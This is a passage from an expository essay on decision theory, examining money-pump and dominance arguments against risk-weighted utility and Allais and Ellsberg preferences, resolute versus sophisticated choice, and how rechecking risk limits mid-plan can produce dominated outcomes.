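|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only after heads | 1 | 3 | 0.3065 |
| Never pay | 2 | 3 | 0.3050 |
| Pay only after tails | 2 | 4 | 0.3035 |
| Pay both times | 1 | 4 | 0.3000 |

If it chooses by its preferences at each point, it carries out the plan at the bottom of its own list.

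To see why the agent's preferences change, we can ignore the fees and suppose that it will take gamble 1 after heads. If it plans on gamble 3 after tails, its overall chance of at least $1M is 55.5 per cent. Planning on gamble 4 instead would reduce this to 55 per cent and add a 5 per cent chance of $5M. With squared weights, the reduction lowers the plan's value by 0.555² − 0.55² ≈ 0.0055 and the chance of the bigger prize raises it by only 0.05² = 0.0025, so before the toss the agent prefers gamble 3. After the coin lands tails, switching from gamble 3 to gamble 4 lowers the value by 0.0021 and raises it by 0.01, so the agent prefers gamble 4.

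If the coin lands tails, the chance the agent would give up and the chance it would gain both double. Their ratio stays the same, so an expected utility maximiser's preference would not change. Before the toss, the REU agent has a high chance of a million, mostly from the heads branch. Because r is steep at high chances, losing half a percentage point matters a lot. After tails, the heads branch is gone and the agent's chance of a million is lower, where r is flatter, so losing a full percentage point matters much less.

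Buchak accepts that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value in her theory, because what it contributes depends on the rest. Thoma and Weisberg illustrate this with a prospect that gives 0, 1 or 2 units with equal chances. With r(p) = p², its REU is 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own. But if we replace those two outcomes with a two-thirds chance of 1/4, the REU of the whole prospect falls to 4/9. An REU agent therefore can't summarise each branch of a tree by a single number and average the results. Rachael Briggs objects that this deprives the agent of a valuable way to simplify decisions, though Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that the objection doesn't defeat the theory.

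### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson uses four premises to get from this tree to the conclusion that the Allais preferences are irrational.

Continuity of strict preference means that if an agent prefers X to Y, it would still prefer X if every outcome of X were slightly worse. Under this premise, the agent would pay a small enough fee to get X instead of Y. The REU agent satisfies the premise, since it would pay any fee below 0.0099 after heads and any fee below 0.0079 after tails.

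The weak principle of equiprobable dominance requires an agent to prefer a prospect that equiprobably dominates another. It implies that the agent should prefer never paying to paying both times. Neither gamble in either of Allais's pairs dominates the other, so accepting this principle doesn't presuppose that the Allais preferences are wrong.

The argument relies mainly on prospect guidance, which requires that an agent, at any point it can reach, not follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there. After the toss, whether the coin lands heads or tails, this rules out refusing to pay the fee. Before the toss, it rules out the plan to pay whichever way the coin lands. An agent with the Allais preferences therefore violates the premise somewhere in this tree, whatever it does.

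We might object that the agent can't choose wrongly before the toss, because it has no choice to make then. Gustafsson replies that the agent's plan covers the choices still to come. He also suggests adding an earlier choice between facing the tree and receiving the dominated prospect. The agent then has a choice at the start, and with the Allais preferences it still ends up with the dominated prospect. He accepts that the premise may have to cover only finite sets of options, because even an expected utility maximiser may have to pick something worse than it could have had when it has infinitely many options, each better than the last.

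A harder question is whether the agent should judge each choice only by what can still happen. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson explicitly assumes that it should. Under this assumption, which he calls decision-tree separability, whether an option is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. A resolute agent, which sticks to its first plan, rejects this assumption.

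The last premise, preferential invulnerability, is Gustafsson's view that one possible situation is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. Without it, the tree would show only that the Allais preferences cause trouble in one unusual case. The premise also makes the argument less sensitive to how people really see a million dollars. Thoma and Weisberg point out that someone with a million can still have a good or bad life, so the money is itself a gamble. When they replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, gamble 2 scores higher than gamble 1 (0.900 against 0.887). Gamble 4 still beats gamble 3, so the Allais pattern disappears.

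Buchak replies that winning a million makes the worst lives much less likely, which skews the curve, and that the pattern returns if the skew is large enough. She adds that people who consider a thought experiment may take the prizes as fixed. Gustafsson's argument works as long as an agent could face outcomes whose utilities really are 0, 1 and 2. But Thoma and Weisberg's result matters more to someone deciding whether to use REU, because it suggests that large sums of money may not produce this trap very often.

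### Ellsberg preferences

The same tree can also lead someone who prefers known odds to a dominated plan. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But they also prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow to one that pays $100 if it is red or yellow. Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, while the number that are red or yellow could be anywhere from 30 to 90.

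REU can't explain this, since it gives each event a single probability, and red can't be both more and less likely than black. Rules that use several probability estimates at once can explain it. But suppose a coin decides which of the two choices the agent faces, and the agent must pay a fee to take the bet it prefers. The agent pays the fee to bet on red after heads and on black or yellow after tails. Whichever colour comes up, this plan wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other, so it gives an even chance of $100, less the fee. If the agent refused to pay, it would bet on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. That plan also wins on exactly one side of the coin for every colour, so it gives the same even chance of $100 without the fee.

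### Paying in advance to avoid a change of mind

Gustafsson adapts another tree from the economist Peter Hammond that doesn't require a coin or two fees. The REU agent draws one of the 100 tickets. If the number is 12 or higher, it receives $1M. If the number is 11 or lower, it chooses between $1M for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M.

Planning to take the sure million amounts to gamble 1, and planning to try for the $5M amounts to gamble 2. Before the draw, the agent prefers to plan on the million, because it values that plan at 1 and the other at 0.9901. But if it gets to choose, taking the million is worth 1 and trying for the $5M is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so it prefers to try for the $5M. It violates prospect guidance whichever option it chooses. But its plan isn't dominated, because trying for the $5M pays more than the million on ten of the tickets.

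Now suppose that, before the draw, someone offers to guarantee the agent $1M and cancel the later choice, for a fee worth 0.005. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would try for the $5M if it had the chance, so refusing the offer would leave it with gamble 2, worth 0.9901. Accepting is worth 0.995, so it pays the fee to prevent its own later choice. Its plan is statewise dominated, because refusing the offer and then taking the sure money would give it the full $1M on every ticket. A naive agent would refuse the offer because it would expect to take the sure money later, but it would end up with gamble 2.

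Gustafsson rebuilds the coin tree in a similar way. Before the toss, the agent can pay a smaller fee, worth 0.002, to be sure of having gamble 2 after heads and gamble 3 after tails. If it refuses, it expects to pay 0.005 whichever way the coin lands, and that prospect is worth 0.300 to it. Accepting is worth 0.305 − 0.002 = 0.303, so it pays. It then ends up with 0.002 less than if it had refused every offer, whatever the coin and the ticket, whereas in the original version it did better on some tickets.

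### Which versions of independence the trees support

Expected utility maximisers avoid dominated plans in these trees because their preferences satisfy Independence. This condition has several versions, and Gustafsson needs more premises to defend the stronger ones. In the table, "mixed with Z" means that the agent gets the original prospect with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and Z otherwise.

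| Version | What it requires | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If the agent prefers X to Y, it doesn't prefer Y mixed with Z to X mixed with Z | Prospect guidance, preferential invulnerability |
| Constant prospects | If the agent prefers X to Y when each is mixed with U, it doesn't prefer Y to X when each is mixed with V | The two above, continuity of strict preference, weak equiprobable dominance |
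| Strong | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers X mixed with Z to Y mixed with Z | The first two, continuity of strict preference, strong equiprobable dominance, completeness, transitivity |
| Biconditional | The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when it finds X mixed with Z at least as good as Y mixed with Z | The same as for the strong version |

Hammond's tree supports the weak version, given two premises that are hard to give up. But the weak version excludes the Allais preferences only if the agent also has a preference between the sure million and the ten-in-eleven chance of $5M. If the agent prefers the chance, as our REU agent does, it contradicts itself in the choice between gambles 1 and 2, and if it prefers the million, it contradicts itself in the choice between gambles 3 and 4. An agent that is indifferent between the million and the chance can have the Allais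 preferences and still satisfy the weak version, which is why Gustafsson needs the coin tree and the constant-prospects version.

His book has a simpler example of a preference that the weak version forbids. An agent offered $1M for sure or an even chance of $3M takes the sure million to avoid ending up with nothing. But the same agent prefers a one-in-three chance of $3M to a two-in-three chance of $1M, since either option could leave it with nothing. The second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options. An agent with r(p) = p² can't have both preferences, because the mixing multiplies the weight on each prize by the same factor, 4/9, but agents with some other risk functions can.

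Neither of the two weaker versions is enough to establish expected utility theory, even together with the theory's other usual axioms. Gustafsson proves this with an invented rule, cancelling utility theory. It sorts outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones, and gives each prospect the value

V = max(chance of a good outcome − chance of a cancelling outcome, 0).

A cancelling outcome only offsets an equal chance of a good one and isn't bad in itself. This rule ranks all prospects without cycles, has no sudden jumps and satisfies both weaker versions of independence. But suppose one prospect gives even chances of a good outcome and a cancelling one, and another gives even chances of a neutral outcome and a cancelling one. The rule values both at 0, even though it ranks the good outcome above the neutral one. Mixing therefore turns a preference into indifference, which only the stronger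 versions of independence rule out, since the weaker ones just rule out reversing the preference. Gustafsson agrees that nobody should follow such a rule, but its existence shows that ruling out reversals is not enough.

He deals with erased preferences by turning them into reversals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two when each is mixed with C. We make A worse, but by so little that the agent still prefers it to B. The mixture containing A is now worse than before, and the agent was indifferent between the original mixture and the one containing B, so it must now prefer the one containing B. Its preference for the worsened A over B therefore reverses when each is mixed with C, which is the pattern that causes trouble in Hammond's tree.

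This argument uses transitivity and the strong principle of equiprobable dominance, by which a prospect is better if it is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The weak principle isn't enough because the two mixtures tie wherever they yield C. Cancelling utility theory violates the strong principle because it ranks the two mixtures in the example equally, although one has a good outcome where the other has a neutral one.

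A similar argument turns indifference into a preference reversal, for example in REU. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticises REU for violating Betweenness, the principle that if you are indifferent between two options, you should also be indifferent to randomising between them. The paper presents this as a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked. With r(p) = p², an agent values 0.25 units for sure as much as an even chance of 1 unit or nothing, but values a coin flip between the two at only 0.1875. If we lower the sure amount to 0.24, the agent prefers the even chance. But when each option is mixed half and half with a sure 0.25, the mixture with 0.24 is worth 0.2425 and the mixture with the even chance is worth 0.1875. The agent's preference has reversed, so Hammond's tree applies again. A theory that satisfies Betweenness avoids this case, but if it allows the Allais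 preferences, it still faces the coin tree.

The stronger versions also require completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Otherwise, an agent that prefers A to B could have no view about the mixtures, and the trees would give it no reason to form one. In the 2020 article, Gustafsson thought that sequential dominance arguments probably couldn't show that completeness is rationally required. His later book gives a money pump argument for completeness, but it needs further assumptions about how cautiously an agent must act when it has no preference.

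Expected utility theory has one more axiom, also called continuity, and the money-pump case for it is weaker. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Such an agent would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death as to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance. Gustafsson finds this almost as bad as paying for nothing, but he concedes that it isn't a true money pump. The agent gets slightly more safety for its money, so refusing to risk some terrible outcomes at any odds need not lead to a dominated plan.

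## Can looking ahead or keeping to a plan avoid the dominated outcome?

Looking ahead helps an agent avoid the dominated outcome in some decision trees, but in others the agent ends up with that outcome because it looked ahead. Keeping to its initial plan would protect the agent in every finite tree, provided the rule it used to choose the plan never selects a dominated plan. But it is hard to explain why an agent that has seen the result of a coin toss should still choose as if the coin hadn't been tossed.

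### What foresight can do

Suppose the professor with cyclic preferences knows from the start that the dean will offer three exchanges at $20 each. She can predict that if she accepted the second offer, the associate post, she would then pay to get her full professorship back and end up with her original contract and $60 less. She therefore stops after the first exchange, which gives her the assistant post. She has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, so nobody has exploited her.

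Gustafsson accepts that foresight lets her avoid this pump, so he rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to end the talks and let her keep the full professorship if she pays $20. If she refuses, he offers the associate post at no charge, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She would accept the last offer. Knowing this, she would accept the second, because she prefers the associate post to the assistant one. Her first choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship less $20, and she pays the $20. She could have kept the professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

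The sophisticated REU agent in Hammond's tree is in the same position. It pays a fee worth 0.005 to cancel a later choice because it predicts that it would gamble. In the coin tree, foresight makes no difference because the agent has nothing to decide before the toss. It pays after heads and after tails, just as a naive agent would.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, builds a similar trap from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. To put numbers on it, suppose the agent values a $100 bet on red at $33.33 but a $100 bet on black, or on yellow, at only $20, because it doesn't know the odds. It can wait for a coin toss and then bet:

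- After heads, it can have $100 if the ball is red, or $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black.
- After tails, it can have $100 if the ball is red, or $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is yellow.

The agent can instead take another bet at once, which pays $1 for certain plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is one in three whatever the mix of colours, so the agent values this bet at $34.33. It predicts that if it waited, it would bet on red whichever way the coin landed, which is worth $33.33, so it takes the immediate bet. But if it had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won the $100 in the same cases and had $1 more in every case.

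The professor's prediction about the third offer assumes that she would still choose sensibly after refusing two offers she should have accepted, and it isn't obvious why she should trust herself to do so. Gustafsson avoids this assumption by designing trees in which the choice that foresight supports ends the series. He then argues by contradiction. If the REU agent in Hammond's tree could rationally refuse the fee, it would still be rational at the later choice and would try for the $5M. Refusing would then be worth 0.9901, less than the 0.995 that paying was worth, so refusing would have been irrational.

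An agent with a more ambitious kind of foresight, which he calls self-regulation, avoids any option that might lead to a prospect it would not have picked from the full list of plans. This stops the professor from paying, since she would never pick the professorship less $20 from the full list. It doesn't help the REU agent in Hammond's tree. From the full list, that agent would pick refusing the fee and then taking the million. Paying leads to a different prospect, and so does refusing, because the agent would later turn down the million. Self-regulation only rules out options the agent can avoid, so it rules out neither. Gustafsson also objects that the argument by contradiction works against self-regulating agents in every tree his case relies on, including the professor's.

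### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the coin tree, a resolute REU agent follows the plan it ranked first, with a value of 0.3065, and pays only after heads. In Hammond's tree, it refuses to pay the fee and takes the million if it draws a ticket numbered 11 or lower. Neither plan is dominated. A resolute agent avoids dominated plans in any finite tree, because a dominated plan can't come first in a ranking that respects dominance.

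To get this protection, the agent gives up separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Jaffray shows this by changing the urn tree. The immediate bet now pays nothing, and the alternative after tails is a bet on black instead of yellow. The best plan at the start is to bet on red whichever way the coin lands. After heads, the agent faces the same two bets as before, with the same odds and the same $2. But a resolute agent bets on red in this tree and on black in the original one, only because the branch it didn't reach is different.

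Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent whose preferences violate independence should give up separability anyway. On his view, a risk the agent has already borne can still matter even if nothing came of it. The example of the mother with one treat shows why this is attractive. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abbie wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to just giving Abbie the treat, so she should toss again. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance.

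But her answer works because the fair toss is itself part of the outcome she cares about, so she can maximise expected utility and satisfy separability. An REU agent that cares only about its final wealth can't explain its choices this way. Ignoring the fees in the coin tree, suppose it sees the coin land tails and must choose between gamble 3 (an 11 per cent chance of $1M) and gamble 4 (a 10 per cent chance of $5M). If heads would have paid about a million, the resolute agent takes gamble 3. If heads would have paid nothing, it takes gamble 4, because before the toss, losing half a percentage point of the chance of winning would have lowered the plan's value by only 0.0005, while the chance of $5M would have raised it by 0.0025. Yet the agent's money, its odds and everything else it says it cares about are the same in both cases.

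Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might keep to a plan, and rejects them all as replies to money pumps.

| Version | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it now prefers to deviate | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so it acts against its own ends |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must drop its old preferences to escape, that counts against them |
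| Constraint | Adopting the plan removes its ability to deviate | Someone who has adopted a plan can still depart from it |
| Second-order | It keeps its preferences but also has a preference for steadfastness | That preference belongs among the ordinary ones |
| Fine-grained | It counts sticking to the plan as part of the outcome | Having once made a plan is no reason in itself to follow it |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | In these trees it does prefer to deviate |

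He has another argument against the revision and constraint versions. If an agent could change its preferences or bind itself at the start, that would be an extra option and should appear in the tree. We could then charge a fee for it. Hammond's tree includes such a fee, and an agent that pays it ends up with a dominated plan.

The conservative version does better where the agent has no preference either way, and it would have kept Abraham on the mountain path once he had set out. But Gustafsson doubts that it can be a requirement, since it's hard to see what is wrong with turning back if the agent doesn't prefer going on. He would have Abraham stay at home instead, because setting out might lead to something worse than staying and can't lead to anything he prefers. In a longer decision tree in Gustafsson's book, even an agent this careful has to pay for what it could have kept.

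Most of the disagreement is about the counter-preferential version. A resolute agent can defend its plan in Hammond's tree because the plan to take the million is worth 1, and the agent would otherwise settle for 0.995. Gustafsson answers that this reason no longer applies once the agent holds ticket 7, because the alternative to the million is then a gamble the agent values at 1.65.

### A preference about the whole course of events

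*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, restates the case for resoluteness as a point of logic. It takes from Hammond the result that dynamic consistency (following through on one's plans) and separability (which the essay calls consequentialism) together imply independence. On this view, dynamic consistency is enough to stop an exploiter, so an agent can keep it, drop separability and violate independence safely.

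The essay originally claimed that sophisticated agents also avoid the dominated outcome. In the comments, Elliott Thornley pointed out that they sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, and the author conceded this. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or replaces them. The author replied that the agent does neither, because its preference is about the whole course of events and stays the same throughout.

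This reply is consistent, but it changes the agent's preferences. An agent that prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4 after tails, because heads might have made it rich, no longer has a fixed preference between the two. To choose, it needs to know which risks it ran earlier and how they might have gone. It also needs to know how far back to look, since every lottery it has ever lost had a winning branch it didn't reach. Neither the essay nor McClennen's principle, as the essay describes it, specifies where the decision tree begins.

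The essay's own example, an agent that bets to maximise the long-run growth of its wealth, is also weaker than it looks. The essay claims that this agent is naturally resolute. One reader objected that an expected utility maximiser also sticks to its plans, so the essay needed an agent that keeps to a plan it would reject if it chose afresh. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the growth-maximising agent behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility, and so satisfies independence.

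The same reader argued that an agent that drops separability forgoes money it could have had. People make the same complaint about money pumps, where it is more serious. A resolute agent that takes gamble 3 after tails gives up gamble 4, which it would otherwise have preferred, but gamble 4 would have paid less on one of the tickets. The agent that pays for both gambles in the coin tree, by contrast, could have had the same odds of the same prizes for less money. Resoluteness therefore doesn't lead to a dominated outcome, and the case against it has to rest on the separate charge that the agent acts against its preferences.

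Scott Garrabrant goes further in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*. He thinks every argument for utility theory he knows of assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. It picks a policy for all the observations it might make and judges the policy as a whole. If that is a reasonable way to care about the world, the REU agent has a reason to give weight to the heads branch after tails. Separability was supposed to settle whether it is reasonable, so neither side can assume its own answer.

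### Cooperation between successive selves

Even an agent willing to be resolute may be unable to work out the best plan. An expected utility maximiser can use dynamic programming, which solves the last choices first, keeps the best option at each and discards the rest. The method relies on Bellman's principle that every part of the best plan is also best when taken alone. The principle fails for a resolute agent with REU preferences, because the value of an option after tails depends on what the plan does after heads. Dynamic programming may therefore discard an option that is part of the best plan.

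The alternative is to compare complete plans, but there can be a great many of them. Suppose an agent sees four coin tosses and chooses between two options after each. Working backwards takes 170 comparisons, even if we treat every combination of earlier tosses and choices separately, while there are 2³⁰ complete plans, or just over a billion.

Jaffray looks for a middle way between sophisticated and resolute choice by treating the agent at each choice point as a separate self. In game-theoretic terms, sophisticated choice is noncooperative, since each self does the best it can given what the later ones will do. McClennen described resoluteness as a cooperative arrangement between the present self and the future ones. Such an arrangement doesn't require the first self to dictate everything. The selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, so they have a better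 chance of cooperating than most groups do.

In the least demanding arrangement, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice, each self promises only to choose options that belong to at least one undominated plan. A plan is undominated if no other plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. To find such plans, the agent can assign a positive probability to each possible event and use dynamic programming to maximise the average payoff. Any plan that maximises this average is undominated. Repeating this with different probabilities gives a smaller tree, in which the agent then makes sophisticated choices using its real preferences.

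This is enough to avoid the dominated outcome in Hammond's tree. Every plan that includes paying the fee is dominated, because refusing the fee and taking the million always leaves the agent with more. So the agent refuses, gambles if it gets the chance, and ends up with a prospect worth 0.9901. At the start it would rather have paid, but the plan it follows isn't dominated.

The arrangement fails in the coin tree if we now count equiprobable dominance. Paying only after heads is an undominated plan, and so is paying only after tails. The promise allows each payment because it belongs to one of these plans, so the agent makes both and ends up with a plan dominated by never paying. Jaffray gives a different tree in which the same thing happens with statewise dominance.

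A stronger method always produces an undominated plan. It works backwards through the smaller tree and keeps only continuations that fit into a complete undominated plan. However, a later self may have to accept something much worse than it could have had, so Jaffray also considers selves that will give up no more than a fixed amount of value.

How much they would have to give up varies greatly. In the coin tree, the agent can carry out its favourite plan if the self that sees tails is willing to lose just 0.0029 by refusing to pay. If that self is less willing, cooperation fails altogether. In Hammond's tree, the self with the winning ticket would have to give up about 0.65, more than two hundred times as much, to take the million. If the first self gave way instead, by refusing the fee and accepting the later gamble, it would give up only 0.0049.

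Jaffray's proposal shows that resoluteness can come in degrees and that an agent can compute it in decision trees of reasonable size. But the proposal doesn't give the later self the reason to cooperate that Gustafsson asks for.

### Is a dominated plan anybody's mistake?

In her book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argued that REU agents are rational over time, and that either resolute or sophisticated choice is enough to justify what they do. Resolute agents avoid the dominated plan. Sophisticated agents are harder to defend because they still follow it.

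The natural defence of the agent is that the better plan was never really available to it. At the start of Hammond's tree, the agent can refuse the fee, but it can't make its later self take the million. Paying is therefore the best choice it has, just as it can be sensible for someone with a gambling habit to pay for a locked savings account. At the later choice the agent also does what it thinks best, so we can't point to a moment when it chose badly.

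Gustafsson can accept all of this, since he is criticizing the agent's preferences, not its first choice. Those preferences are the reason the agent can't rely on its later self to take the million. He also argues that if a series of choices is irrational, something must be irrational at some moment within it. A rule that counted the series as irrational, but no choice, belief or preference in it, could never guide an agent, because nobody makes a whole series of choices at once. If each choice was right given the agent's preferences, the fault must lie in the preferences, which the agent has throughout.

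To resist this, one has to deny that the series is irrational. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, aims to rebut arguments that infer what it is rational to believe and prefer from how rational agents would behave over time. Hedden later developed a view called time-slice rationality, and DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on it to doubt that rationality requires agents to carry out their plans. On this view, you and your future self are in principle no more a single decision-maker than you and another person are.

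In the firm with two traders, one trader was more cautious than the other, and together they left the firm $7 worse off than it could have been, but neither was irrational. If Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent are like the two traders, a dominated plan is a failure of coordination. The comparison is imperfect. The traders disagreed because they had different attitudes to risk, while the REU agent has the same utilities and risk function throughout and disagrees with itself because it applies one rule at two points in the tree.

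Time-slice rationality and Garrabrant's updatelessness each offer a reply to the money-pump argument, but a defender of REU can't easily use both. An updateless agent follows through on a plan because it still cares about the branches that didn't happen. On the time-slice view, having planned to do something gives the agent no special reason to do it now.

Rachael Briggs objects that sophisticated choice can't vindicate REU agents. The agent follows a plan that it ranked at the start below another plan on the tree, so it isn't merely trading one good thing for another. Briggs also objects that the parts of a gamble have no stable value in REU, which matters for theorists too. If an agent is resolute, a theorist who models its choice between gambles 3 and 4 but leaves out an earlier coin toss may predict the wrong choice.

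Buchak replies that REU agents are still rational, both at each moment and over time, and that they can simplify their decisions in natural ways. But she accepts that the objections identify real disadvantages, and describes the loss of stable values as a practical one that makes ordinary decisions harder. So the two sides largely agree about what a sophisticated REU agent will do in these trees, and for someone choosing a decision rule, that matters more than their dispute about whether doing it is irrational. Any argument from the trees that would settle the dispute needs a premise that one side rejects.

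Richard Pettigrew looks for a fault that doesn't depend on time. Suppose a bet on heads pays 100 units or nothing, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting pays 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50. An REU agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. If we treat these values as estimates of what the options will pay and add up the squared errors, the total is 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second, whichever way the coin lands. Buchak points out that this shows only that the REU agent's set of estimates is dominated, not that the agent will choose a dominated option. The result also depends on squaring, which penalises large errors more heavily. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead, the total is 100 for both agents.

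Another objection is that these arguments would count against any agent that prefers more money to less. In one example, an agent gets an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to what it has. It can stop at any time and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a dollar more. Wherever it stops, stopping one offer later would have been better, so an agent that prefers more money must follow a dominated plan. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer, because the agent would then foresee the loss and refuse the first one. The only thing he treats as a sign of irrationality is paying for what one could have kept, which an expected utility maximiser with foresight can avoid even here. Missing out on a sure gain can't be avoided in this case, which is a reason to apply the dominance test only to finite decision trees.

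### Staying away from exploiters

A more practical reply is that nobody faces decision trees like these, or that anyone who does can walk away. The reader who criticised the approach in *On The Independence Axiom* for forgoing available money also asked whether anyone had ever used Allais preferences to take money from real people. A quick search found no such experiment. That is very weak evidence, and Gustafsson would consider it irrelevant because he thinks one possible case is enough.

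For someone choosing a rule, it matters more that the loss can be small. In Hammond's tree, the REU agent can lose at most 0.0099 units of utility. If utility rises evenly over the first million dollars, that is $9,900 for an agent who is almost certain to end up with at least a million.

But an agent that avoids tricksters can still incur the loss. The draw could be an ordinary lottery, and the fee could go to a lawyer who charges everyone the same for a binding contract. The lawyer doesn't need to know anything about the agent's preferences, and the agent has no reason to stay away, since it judges the contract to be worth the fee.

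Information can have the same effect. The agent would take the million if it had to choose before seeing its ticket, but would gamble if it saw the ticket first. It would therefore pay up to $9,900 not to look, although it could look for free and still take the million.

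## What happens when a limit on risk is checked again at every step?

If an agent applies a risk limit once, at the start, and keeps to the best plan within it, it avoids dominated plans as long as its measure of risk respects dominance. But if the agent checks the limit again after learning something on the way, a plan that was within the limit can now exceed it. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) uses a simple journey to show that an agent that rechecks its limit in this way can end up worse off whatever happens.

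### A journey with a limit on delay

The agent wants to get from A to C. It can go through B or through another junction, B′, and a short road leads from B′ to B. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the agent finds out which only when it reaches B or B′. The roads take the following times in minutes.

| Road | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
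| A to B′ | 10 | 10 |
| B′ to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
| B′ to C | 60 | 70 (chance 0.8) or 150 (chance 0.2) |

The agent minimises its expected travel time, but it also wants to avoid a huge delay. It therefore requires the entropic risk of its total travel time, X, to be at most 130 minutes. The entropic risk measure is

ERM(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)],

here with γ = 0.1. A journey that takes 100 minutes for certain has a risk of exactly 100. For an uncertain journey, the exponential gives long delays extra weight, so the risk is higher than the average. The formula is the CARA certainty equivalent rewritten for losses. An agent that simply minimised entropic risk would be maximising expected utility, and would never choose a dominated plan.

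The agent has five plans.

| Plan | Time if normal | Time if busy | Expected time | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 104.0 |
| To B′, then straight on | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| To B′, then detour through B | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 109.0 |
| To B′, then detour if normal, straight on if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 127.8 |
| To B′, then straight on if normal, detour if busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 109.1 |

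(Osogami and Morimura's own table mistakenly gives the last plan the same description as the fourth.)

All five plans are within the limit, so the agent picks the fourth, which we'll call the flexible plan, and goes to B′. If it finds normal traffic there, the whole trip will take 65 minutes by the detour or 70 straight on, so it takes the detour as planned.

If the agent finds busy traffic, the flexible plan requires it to go straight on. Going straight on now has an expected total of 96 minutes and a risk of 143.9, which is over the limit. The detour gives a total of 125 minutes for certain and is the only option within the limit, so the agent takes it.

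The agent therefore goes from A to B′ to B to C whatever the traffic, and arrives after 65 or 125 minutes. If it had gone directly to B, it would have arrived after 60 or 120. Its route is statewise dominated, and it loses five minutes on every journey. Ignoring the ten minutes it has already travelled doesn't help, because the risk of going straight on is then 133.9, which is still too high.

### How news makes the same plan riskier

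Almost all of the flexible plan's risk comes from the 160-minute journey. At the start, that journey has a 4 per cent chance, so the risk is about 160 + 10 ln 0.04 = 127.8. If traffic is busy, the chance rises to 20 per cent and the risk to about 160 + 10 ln 0.2 = 143.9. The agent knew at the start that traffic could be busy and took this into account.

Whether the agent makes this mistake depends on the limit. If the limit were 120, the agent would reject the flexible plan at the start and go through B. If it were 150, the agent would follow the flexible plan to the end. The agent takes the dominated route only if the limit is at least 127.8 and below 143.9, so it would do better with a limit on either side of that range.

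A limit on the chance of a bad outcome has the same effect. Suppose the agent accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of travelling for more than 130 minutes. The flexible plan has a 4 per cent chance of this at the start and a 20 per cent chance in busy traffic, so the agent again changes its mind and takes the detour. The probability at the start is the weighted average of the probabilities the agent might have after the news, in this case 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 per cent. If the news can change the probability, some possible news must therefore raise it, and a plan that was just within the limit will then exceed it.

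Expected costs behave in the same way. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must go through one of two tunnels while keeping its expected wheel damage to at most 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, which would cause damage of 10, so its expected damage is exactly 5. The rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. If it indicates rocks, Tunnel A's expected damage rises to 8, and otherwise it falls to 2.

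The best plan at the start is to go through tunnel A in both cases. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", because half the time the rover knowingly exceeds its damage limit even though it could stay within it. In their numerical version, this plan has an expected reward of 12, compared with 10 for choosing tunnel B at the start. A rover that heads for tunnel A and re-plans when it gets bad news earns less on average than one that chooses tunnel B at the start. A lower average isn't dominance, but the rover loses reward for the same reason that the traveller loses time.

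The traveller, like the REU agent, violates independence. In busy traffic, the traveller prefers a certain 125 minutes to a gamble between 80 and 160. But when each is mixed with an 80 per cent chance of 65 minutes, the traveller prefers the mixture with the gamble. This kind of reversal causes trouble in Hammond's tree. It comes from the cutoff at 130 here, rather than from the curve of the risk function as it did for the REU agent. As Osogami and Morimura emphasise, expected time and entropic risk are each consistent over time, but a problem that uses one as the objective and the other as a limit may not be.

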